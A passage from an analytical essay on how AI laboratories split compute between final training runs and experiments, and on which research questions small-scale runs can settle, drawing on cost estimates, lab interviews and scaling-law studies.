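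Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had better data for a smaller developer. They measured the GPU-hours that the Allen Institute for AI used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 17.8%. The rest went to development, including hyperparameter searches, ablations and failed runs. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that the institute used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

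| Developer and period | Share of final runs | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | estimated spending |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | estimated spending on final runs, disclosed total |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | estimated spending on final runs, disclosed total |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 17.8% | measured GPU-hours |
| Kyutai, Moshi | under 4% | logged GPU-hours |

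The five shares differ by a factor of more than five, partly because the projects differed. Morrison and colleagues found that final runs took 31.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining compute but less than 9% of the compute at every later stage. For Moshi, the final run took 15.5% of the compute Kyutai spent on the underlying language model, a fairly standard component, but only 3.9% of what it spent pretraining the new speech model built on it. Developers seem to experiment more when they do something new. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

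Older estimates put the share of final runs much higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that total development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, which makes the final run about 45% of the total. One of its main examples was Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers put the total at roughly twice the largest run. That estimate covers single models, while the OpenAI figure covers a whole company, including basic research and unreleased models, so the drop from 45% to 10% partly reflects a change in what people measured. But developers probably do experiment more now. Development of the Allen Institute's earlier models, for example, took only about half of the compute.

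Spending also differs from the amount of computation performed. Chips sit idle more during experiments, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If final runs reach 30% of a chip's peak speed, experiments reach 15%, and final runs take 10% of the spending, then final runs perform 18% of the operations. Lower utilisation during development would therefore make the gap between development and final runs smaller when measured in operations, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write, because an idle chip costs money but performs no operations.

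### What the rest of the money buys

A figure like 10% for final runs leaves 90% for everything else, including the large de-risking runs before GPT-4.5 and any large model that OpenAI trained and decided not to release. It therefore doesn't show that 90% of the research is done on small models.

The same budget could pay for very different research. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs would have bought about eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5 at $390 million each, or 450,000 experiments at $10,000 each. In the invented laboratory above, 15 runs at 10% of full size, or 15,000 runs at 0.01%, could replace all 5,105 experiments, and experiments would still take 60% of total compute.

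Where researchers have reported the sizes of their experiments, large ones took most of the compute. At Kyutai, runs that used more than a GPU-month took most of it. An earlier paper from Morrison's group, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), found that about 70% of development costs went to experiments on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Those models were small by the standards of a frontier laboratory, but the largest model the group finally trained had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments were close to full size in parameters. Some of them may have stopped early, and a full-size model trained for a tenth as long uses only a tenth of the compute.

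Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the biggest companies spend most of their compute on experiments because experiments often need a lot of it, for example to test whether an algorithm scales well. If most experiments were very cheap, it would be hard to spend billions on them. The inference is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has the distribution of run sizes that would confirm it.

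Anthropic's more recent IPO filing doesn't show what share of its compute goes to final training runs or to small ones, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training and research. Anthropic filed publicly to list its shares on 26 October 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and disclosed $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

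### What laboratory staff have said

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has made the most direct statement about proportions. In a December interview on the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said most people might be surprised that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into "training the actual artifact". This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for the year before, and Chen presumably knows the real numbers. However, he gave no figure, so exploration's share could be anything above half.

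Chen used "exploration" to mean the search for the next paradigm, and his example was OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models. He described the purpose of the compute but not the size of the runs, and a project to find a new way of training models could include some very large ones. He was also contrasting OpenAI with laboratories that he said copy others and chase benchmarks, so he had a reason to stress exploration.

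Chen also said that much of the work of building a big model is making small percentage gains, for example by speeding up the low-level code and getting the numerics right. Engineers who do this work may rarely run small experiments of the kind Dean and Shazeer described, so a count of experiments would miss most of what they do.

No published survey appears to have asked staff at frontier laboratories what share of their runs, time or compute goes to small models. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) has the closest evidence, from 2020 interviews with 11 of the heaviest users of a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Seven said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive training runs on a single GPU, for purposes such as tuning hyperparameters, and four of those seven put the share above 95%. Most of the interviewees were not training large language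 models, and they were asked about the number of jobs, not how much compute those jobs used. Their answers fit the cluster logs, which also show many tiny jobs, but they don't show how frontier laboratories use most of their chips.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory with a fixed budget for experiments has to choose between many small runs and a few larger ones. In the invented example, one run at 10% of full size uses as much compute as 20 runs at 0.5%, or 1,000 at 0.01%. If researchers have a long list of untested ideas, the 1,000 small runs may be more useful. They may learn more from the larger run if they have a dozen changes that all did well in small tests and don't know which will still work at larger scale.

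How selective the laboratory is at each step determines where the compute goes. If a share p of ideas passes one stage, and the next stage uses runs k times as large, then:

compute at next stage ÷ compute at this stage = p × k

In the example, 100 of 5,000 ideas pass the smallest test, so p is 2%, and the next runs are 50 times as large. Multiplying the two gives 1, so both stages use the same amount of compute. If the laboratory let 5% through instead, it would have 250 runs at 0.5%, and keeping one in twenty of those would leave 12 or 13 runs at 10%. Each of these two stages would use 1.25 units of compute. The smallest runs would fall from a third of experimental compute to a sixth, but would still be 95% of all experiments. A laboratory that lets more ideas through to avoid rejecting good ones too early therefore needs more compute for large experiments.

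Epoch AI reports a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, and Chen described a research staff of about 500. By a rough estimate, a run using 0.01% of GPT-4.5's training compute would cost about $39,000. If each of the 500 researchers started one every working day, the runs would cost $4.9 billion a year, more than half of the budget. Most everyday tests must therefore be smaller or less frequent. A test of an hour or two, like the ones Dean described at Google, would need more than 9,000 H100 chips to use 0.01% of GPT-4.5's training compute, so these tests are probably much smaller. If the 5,000 tiny experiments in the example each used 0.001% of the final run's compute, together they would take less than 5% of experimental compute.

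OpenAI also can't split its compute evenly among projects. Chen said in December 2025 that he and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, ranked about 300 projects every one to two months. An equal split of $9 billion would give each project $30 million for the year, which isn't enough for a single run at a tenth the size of GPT-4.5. Chen said the hardest decisions were the ones where they had to tell people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now.

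In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, a June 2026 interview for the podcast Latent Space, he explained how the company divides its compute. Each research organisation ties three to five bets to the main roadmap, and these get large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools that they can give to ideas they believe in, or use to adjust the allocations from above. He named three organisations (pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training), which would make nine to fifteen bets in all. If a dozen bets shared half of a $9 billion budget, each would have $375 million, about the cost of one GPT-4.5 run.

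Chen didn't say how much compute goes to the bets and how much to the pools, or how large the runs inside a bet are. A bet could consist of one enormous run or thousands of modest ones. But a laboratory that spreads its compute thinly across 300 projects can run only small experiments, and OpenAI can run larger ones by concentrating its compute on a few projects.

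## Which questions can small runs settle?

A laboratory that concentrates its compute on a dozen large projects has to answer most of its other questions with small runs. Small runs can settle a question when they would lead researchers to the same choice as the final model. The small and final models can differ greatly in loss, and an improvement can grow or shrink with scale, as long as the ranking of the options stays the same or changes predictably.

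No lab has published a list of the questions that small runs can settle. Interviews and papers suggest five: which changes make an architecture more efficient, which optimizer to use, how to set learning rates, how to filter and mix training data, and whether the code has bugs. The evidence is weakest for filtering and mixing data.

### What researchers settle cheaply

A short run can test a change that affects only a model's speed or memory use. ZeRO, for example, splits the data that training keeps in memory among many chips, so that a larger model fits. This doesn't change what the model learns, so an engineer can test it with a few training steps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that 9 of 36 published innovations took a negligible number of operations to test, many of them for this reason. Some of these tests still needed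 a lot of hardware. He estimates that the ZeRO experiments used hardware capable of 50 quadrillion operations a second, or about 50 H100s.

Other architectural changes slightly reduce the computation in each step or slightly lower the loss. RMSNorm, a simplified way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range, removes some arithmetic from every layer. The savings grow with the number of layers, but so does the rest of the computation, so the proportion saved stays about the same. This would explain why Gundlach and colleagues saw almost no change with scale in the combined multiplier for most improvements since 2017. For changes like these, a comparison at one small size is nearly enough.

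The best learning rate changes with model size, but researchers can work out how. Each number that a layer produces is a sum over the layer's inputs. Adam, the update rule behind most language models, moves every parameter by roughly the same step, regardless of the size of its gradient. If a layer has n inputs and all n parameters move in the helpful direction, the output moves by about n steps. A layer twice as wide therefore overshoots at the narrower layer's best learning rate, and halving the rate corrects this.

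With rules of this kind, a team can search for good settings on a tiny model and convert them for a large one. *MiniCPM* (2024) describes such a search on a model of 9 million parameters, with 90 million tokens of training text per trial. By the usual formula, each trial took about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on an H100 at full speed. Other developers find the best value of a setting at several small model sizes, fit a curve, and extend it to larger sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that many of these methods work reasonably well.

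The update rule, which researchers call the optimiser, also takes little compute to test. Rules like Adam compute each parameter's step from the history of that parameter's own corrections, and the arithmetic is the same in a model of any size. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper on AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But researchers comparing two rules have to tune both carefully, because poor tuning hurts a small model more than a large one.

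Small runs can catch most coding faults because they share most of their code with large runs. If a bug lets the model see the token it is supposed to predict, the loss falls impossibly low whether the model has 4 million parameters or 400 billion. Subtler faults can show up as a pattern across several sizes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that if well-tuned small models don't follow a scaling law, researchers should suspect the settings, the model or the implementation. Small runs can't catch faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

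Small tests of data may be useful too, because a page of spam wastes training steps in a model of any size. But Lourie and colleagues exclude data questions from their method, which relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. If the data changes, the same loss no longer implies the same abilities. A mixture with more textbooks and less code might reach a lower loss on ordinary prose but produce a model that writes worse programs.

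The team then has to test abilities directly. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of such tests improved reliably with scale. A filter can also suit a small run but not a large one because it leaves too little text. Suppose a strict filter keeps 2 trillion tokens. An experiment that uses 10 billion won't run out, but a final run as long as Llama 3.1's, at 15.6 trillion, would have to repeat the text about eight times. A researcher can see this problem by counting tokens, but it is harder to predict how much a larger model would still learn from the text the filter removed.

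### Where did the big advances come from?

Researchers also disagree about how much compute the most important past advances needed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, argued that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions and had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He was asking whether AI systems could set off a rapid series of algorithmic improvements without more chips. If the best algorithms can be validated only in large runs, chips would limit the pace of those improvements.

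*Rethinking LLM Advancement* by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), the preprint behind the essay, divides innovations into two classes. As Josephson puts it, a compute-independent advance helps at small scale and continues to help, perhaps more, as scale increases. A compute-dependent advance helps only with a lot of compute, and otherwise has little effect or even does harm. The team reviewed the history of several model families, then tested some techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the original's size. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. Josephson contrasted this with 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale, and guessed that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total gain.

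A critic who replied to the essay online called the historical claim false, saying that the three biggest advances in the essay (the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention) all first appeared in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some seven orders of magnitude below a current frontier run. The critic thought the important question was whether researchers can use mostly small experiments to find improvements that work at large scale, even if those improvements don't work equally well at small scale.

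The original Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), supports the critic. It reports that its biggest translation model trained for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett puts eight P100s at 85 trillion operations a second, so 3.5 days at full speed comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. He estimates 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in the paper combined. Grok 4's training run used some 20 million times as much compute as the 3.5-day run.

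The Transformer was also clearly better at that size. On English-to-German translation it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points of BLEU, the standard score for translation, and a smaller version also beat them with a fraction of their training compute. Because its benefit appeared at small scale and grew with size, the Transformer fits Josephson's definition of a compute-independent advance rather than a compute-dependent one.

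Mixture of experts, in which a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, also roughly fits the critic's account. *Attention Is All You Need* gives the training compute of one earlier mixture-of-experts translation system as 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for English to German and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for English to French. The higher figure is twelve times the critic's, but still less than a millionth of a frontier run.

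By the essay's own account, the first tests of multi-query attention were mostly on small models. The technique saves memory when a model writes text. In ordinary attention, the model stores a separate set of numbers for each of its parallel "heads" for every token so far. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads stores a thirty-second as much. Researchers can calculate this saving without training a model, and need runs only to find out how much the sharing reduces quality. Josephson's team measured training loss, saw no gain, and treated the technique as an example of an advance that helps only at scale. The critic objected that the technique was never meant to lower the loss, and that it was the only compute-dependent technique the team had tested. Josephson acknowledged that the classifications rested on one small model and a reading of the literature,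 with no tests at several sizes.

The critic is therefore right about where these advances first appeared. But Josephson's claim also covered validation, and researchers have to extrapolate from small runs when a method's advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is twice as efficient as its rival at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows by the same factor for each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about sevenfold at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so small runs would at least show that the method's advantage was growing.

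Gundlach and colleagues give an idea of how much such methods matter. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, and concluded that methods whose advantage grows with scale explain much of the rest. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that measure a hundredfold gain is a little under half of a 22,000-fold one. At least half is left for everything else, which is a lot, but far less than Josephson's 99%. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM was visible in models of under 30 million parameters, so small runs were enough to show that the lead depended on scale.

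The critic conceded that the versions of these techniques in today's models probably do depend on larger experiments, and that three famous breakthroughs are a biased sample, because big improvements are easier to spot and people tend to find them early and with little compute. Most of the gains that laboratories now combine are a few percent each. The critic thought it quite plausible that today's unpublished improvements are much harder to predict from small runs than the old ones were.

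Josephson had already answered a similar objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who argued that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small next to GPT-4's run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and probably large enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas. A hundred H100s running for a week at a third of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is nearly 800 times the compute of the Transformer's 3.5-day run and 0.004% of Grok 4's. Josephson and the critic agree that a laboratory can find such ideas without frontier runs, but disagree about whether an organisation with only a few chips could find them too.

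### Sutskever and Barnett on the compute behind past ideas

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company that had no product when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped build, used two GPUs. He also said that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated with about two of today's. The paper's experiments ran on eight P100s, and by Barnett's figures even 64 P100s have a lower peak speed than one H100. Sutskever added that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably not the most compute-heavy thing in the world.

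He concluded that research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount ever. He thought more compute does help in building the very best system, especially when everyone is using the same methods.

Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer and which was brittle. Sutskever mostly talked about funding. SSI had raised $3 billion, and he said that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and product features, and split the rest among many projects. He added that a company doing something different doesn't need the maximum scale to prove it. He didn't say how a small test would distinguish a good idea from a brittle one. He also had an interest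 in the answer, since SSI has less compute than its competitors.

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The table gives five of his estimates, with the time one H100 would need at full speed.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original paper | H100 time |
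|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer, 2017 | model architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| AdamW, 2018 | updates the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | steadies the numbers between layers | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap on total compute at the level of GPT-2's training run, about 10²¹ FLOP, or under a limit of eight H100s. Among the innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs grows by a factor of about 5 a year, so these experiments have become larger while their share of a frontier run's compute has roughly halved each year.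 If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is beyond the reach of most universities.

His figures cover only the experiments in the first published paper. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the paper built on, most of the later tests that showed the method still worked in bigger models, and everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. The catalogue is good evidence that researchers often discover useful methods with little compute, but it underestimates the compute needed before anyone trusted those methods in a final run.

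Barnett thinks limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Josephson expects export controls on chips to slow it by making the major breakthroughs harder to find and validate. They disagree partly because Barnett counts innovations, whereas Josephson weighs them by their effect. For example, the Transformer is one of 36 innovations on Barnett's list, but Josephson attributes the largest part of the gain to it.

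### How small can an experiment be?

Many researchers distrust experiments on very small models because scaling laws fitted to them have been hard to reproduce. Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, cite a survey that found that scaling laws are unreliable when based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer. They argue that models this small are usable and that researchers haven't tuned them enough.

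They trained language models based on Meta's Llama design at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, used the next two to check their methods, and kept the largest for a final test. At each size they drew random values for seven settings, including the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the length of the warm-up at the start of training. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. By the usual formula, the main runs took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, slightly more than it took to train GPT-2.

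The number of combinations mattered more than any other choice they studied. With 4 per size, they could find no scaling law. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was visible but predicted the larger models poorly. It became accurate at 256. Other decisions that researchers have argued about, such as whether to count certain parameters, made little difference. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

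Small models need more searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 72% chance of missing that range with the smaller model and a 27% chance with the larger one. If a researcher compares two methods this way, the result may depend mostly on which method got the luckier settings.

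Lourie and colleagues explain the change geometrically. Near the best settings, the loss forms a bowl that is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the others. Only the steep directions matter for tuning. The researchers call the number of steep directions the effective number of hyperparameters, and it fell to one as the models grew. Their analysis of random search ignores run-to-run noise. It finds that the distance from the best loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of combinations of settings tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If 100 combinations are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when γ is 1, and about 860 when γ is 3. They recommend searching thoroughly with small runs, then using those settings in larger runs with small adjustments.

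Lourie and colleagues tried this approach on the question of where a Transformer should place its normalisation steps, which keep its internal numbers in a steady range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle it. The original design normalised after adding each sublayer's output to its input (post-norm), and later researchers moved the step in front of the sublayer (pre-norm). A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data, and a theoretical analysis finally settled the matter in 2020. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at three model sizes. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the computation needed for a run grew with the square of model size.

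| Parameters | Runs, both designs | Cost, in runs of a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 639 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 640 | 0.6 |
| 134 million | 256 | 4.0 |

The whole comparison used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model, and the 639 smallest runs used almost none of it. The total is about 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly twice that including the extra runs that lower the learning rate from saved checkpoints. One H100 at a third of its peak speed would need about eleven weeks. That is slow for a student with one chip, but a frontier laboratory could do a thousand such studies with less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

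Pre-norm was easier to tune at each size and had the lower loss over the range the researchers explored. But when they fitted each design's scaling law separately, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed that both designs would approach the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and because they trusted the scaling laws most near the sizes they had tested. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, whereas a team facing a new question would have to decide how far to trust the extrapolation without that help.

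In another test, they fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged at large scale, because predictions there depend mainly on the estimated irreducible loss, which varied widely between samples. The fits did predict the 268-million-parameter model well, at eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, but Llama 3.1 is about 1,500 times larger than the model they predicted.

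## Which questions can only runs near full scale settle?

To find out whether a change would help the final model, a laboratory would ideally train that model many times, with the change in half of the runs, and compare the averages. No developer can afford this at the frontier, so every cheaper test replaces part of the ideal experiment with something else. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat research on training recipes as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. A recipe is everything the developers control, including the architecture, the data and the settings. The quantity they want to know is:

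effect = average result with the change − average result without it

To estimate the effect of a change, the rest of the training recipe has to match the one the laboratory plans to use. König and colleagues classify errors in these estimates using four kinds of validity from the social sciences. An estimate lacks statistical validity if it rests on too few runs, and internal validity if something other than the change caused the difference. It lacks external validity if the effect is real but doesn't carry over to the planned recipe, and construct validity if the experiment changed or measured the wrong thing. Each strategy for using less compute has its own weak points.

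| Cheaper strategy | Example | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Train smaller models | 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion | External: the effect may change with size or with the rest of the recipe |
| Substitute another change or measurement | Give a finished model extra training on maths text instead of pretraining on it | Construct: the substitute may have a different effect |
| Compare published models | Check whether a newer architecture goes with better scores | Internal: newer models also use different data, and developers may publish only their best scores. Statistical: few runs have full documentation |
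| Run many experiments inside one training run | Treat each document as a separate subject | Internal: all documents change the same parameters, so they affect one another |

Experiments on small models can have strong statistical and internal validity, because researchers can repeat the runs and change one thing at a time. But to show whether a result carries over to a larger model, someone has to train one and compare. In one success that König and colleagues cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models that used 1,000 times less compute. They also cite many failures, especially when researchers carried a result from one recipe to another. Their paper draws on existing studies and doesn't estimate how often results from small models fail to transfer.

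When a small model gives a misleading result, researchers can sometimes find out with a model that is larger but still smaller than the final one. How large it must be depends on why the small result fails, and interviews and published work point to five causes. Some methods help only above a certain size, and task scores don't always improve when the loss does. Changes that each work on their own can interfere with one another when combined. Training can become numerically unstable at larger scale, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together.

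### Methods that need a minimum size

A researcher interviewed by Forethought said in March 2024 that some techniques fail at small scale but work with more compute. The researcher said reinforcement learning from human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 but works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. In this method, people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. The researcher also mentioned generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images or other data that a second network can't tell from real examples.

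Owen (2024) quotes a similar remark in *Automation of AI R&D*, a report on eight interviews by Epoch AI. While explaining why frontier research would be hard to automate, a participant he calls P6 mentioned new training methods that "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work." P6 didn't name a method and was talking about novelty, not how to plan experiments. Four of the eight participants had developed large models at frontier companies or led open-source projects, but Owen doesn't say whether P6 was one of them.

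Both remarks are more than two years old, and neither researcher explained the cause. One plausible reason is that feedback can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related method in which the model writes 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, picks the best one for further training. If one answer in ten is good, 30 tries will include at least one good answer 96% of the time. If only one in a thousand is good, that falls to 3%, so the model rarely has a good answer to learn from.

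Taken at face value, the feedback example puts the threshold between the training compute of GPT-2 and that of GPT-3. Training at the top of that range required a frontier run in 2020, but 1,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would now finish it in about ten days. A laboratory would also need to pretrain the model only once to test many feedback methods on it. The method needed a large model in absolute terms, but training one that size is now a small experiment for a leading laboratory.

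Later work also suggests that the number of parameters doesn't set the threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open models. The smallest has about 0.9 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2, but its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, some thirty times GPT-2's. The team used reinforcement learning on it, but the maths recipe caused the model's outputs to lose their variety, so the team alternated between maths and coding. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training and needed an extra stage to correct this. Most of this training relied on automatic checks of the model's work, not on people's preferences, so it doesn't directly test what the Forethought interviewee said.

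A method can also help small models but fail on the largest. Meta found that its Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote much better code after training on examples generated by a larger, more capable model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no better model to learn from, and training it on its own examples didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta then had the model write about a million coding dialogues, ran the code through automatic checks and tests, and kept only the dialogues that passed. A smaller experiment might have exposed the problem if Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter model on its own output, because that would have reproduced the largest model's situation.

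A medium-sized run will reveal a method's threshold only if the threshold is below the run's size. Suppose a method's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01% and 100% of the final run's compute on a logarithmic scale. A run at 1% would reveal half of such methods, and a run at 10% would reveal three-quarters. The remaining quarter would look useless until the laboratory tried them at close to full size. The Forethought interviewee suggested picking the smallest scale that still gives most of the information, but a researcher who doesn't know the threshold has to guess that scale.

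### Task scores that leave the smooth curve

Loss usually behaves predictably as models grow. The K2 team trained four of its models, of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens and adjusted their settings together according to size. After normalisation, the four loss curves were nearly identical, even though only one model used a mixture of experts. The most compute-heavy run used just under 1% of Grok 4's compute.

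Task scores can change much more abruptly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. Its score is then that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Score on the task | Expected correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 3 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 54 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 174 |
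| 95% | 59.9% | 299 |

When a task has many steps and is scored only on whether all of them are right, small models that get 50% and 60% of the steps right would score close to zero. A researcher might conclude that they can't do the task at all, though scoring each step separately would show steady improvement. Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly at some model size. Finer measurement removes the apparent jump in some cases but not in others.

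Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often task scores follow a smooth curve. They trained no new models. They reanalysed the results of an earlier study, which had pretrained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. The curve they looked for has the form:

score = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here x is the model's prediction error on text it hasn't trained on, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the data. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

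They also found that the text used to measure prediction error affects the comparison. Two of the collections in the earlier study were C4, which consists of web pages, and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a standard test of common sense, models trained on the two collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured error on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, C4 seemed to be much better training data. On a question-answering test called CoQA, switching from C4 to the code reversed which collection looked better. A laboratory could therefore pick different training data because of a measurement choice unrelated to the data's quality.

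They also compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study, which used 200 saved models with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test, went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

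The BoolQ result suggests that a medium-sized run can help by widening the range of sizes to which researchers fit the curve. The 39% is less informative about leading laboratories, because it depends on which tasks the earlier study included, and a laboratory can choose to rely on the predictable ones. Lourie and colleagues also say that their finding describes current practice, which better measurement may improve. The K2 team chose its mix of training text by predicting how well models would do on benchmarks at production scale, rather than by their scores in small experiments, and this led it to use more web text. Checking that choice directly would have taken another full run with a different mix.

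A run at a tenth of full size can show whether scores are following the predicted curve, and it can raise scores on some tasks from near zero. How the final model will do on tasks that every smaller model fails remains unknown. A lab can forecast its next model's loss quite well, but it has to train the model to learn which new tasks it can do.

### Changes that clash when combined

Improvements often fail to stack, as Shazeer described. One likely reason is that each test compares a change with a particular baseline, which the other changes in the bundle alter. König and colleagues describe this as a problem of external validity across recipes. They cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training text stayed the same. In another study, the best choice of data in small-model tests changed when the researchers varied other training settings.

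For example, when engineers increase the batch size during training, they usually increase the learning rate too. The Adam optimizer scales each step using a running average of the squares of recent gradients (the corrections that training calculates for each parameter). As *COPUS* (2026) explains, this average still reflects the old batch size just after the switch. For a few steps the updates are too large, and the loss jumps. Both changes make sense, but the combination fails because of the average stored in a third component, the optimizer.

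Clashes like this depend on all the parts running together and don't necessarily need a large model. A de-risking run would probably reveal most of them if it included any settings changes planned for mid-training. Finding the cause takes more compute. Suppose a bundle of 16 changes fails because of a single bad one. The team can find it in four runs by testing half of the changes, keeping whichever half contains the problem, and repeating. If each run used 10% of the final run's compute, the four would use 40%, compared with 4% if each used 1%. If two changes work separately but clash with each other, splitting the bundle may put them in different halves. Both halves would then pass, and the team would need more runs.

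It is therefore useful to reproduce a clash at the smallest size where it still occurs. The clashes a medium-sized run would miss are those that get worse with size or build up over a long run. No lab seems to have published how many clashes it first found in a final run.

### Training that becomes unstable

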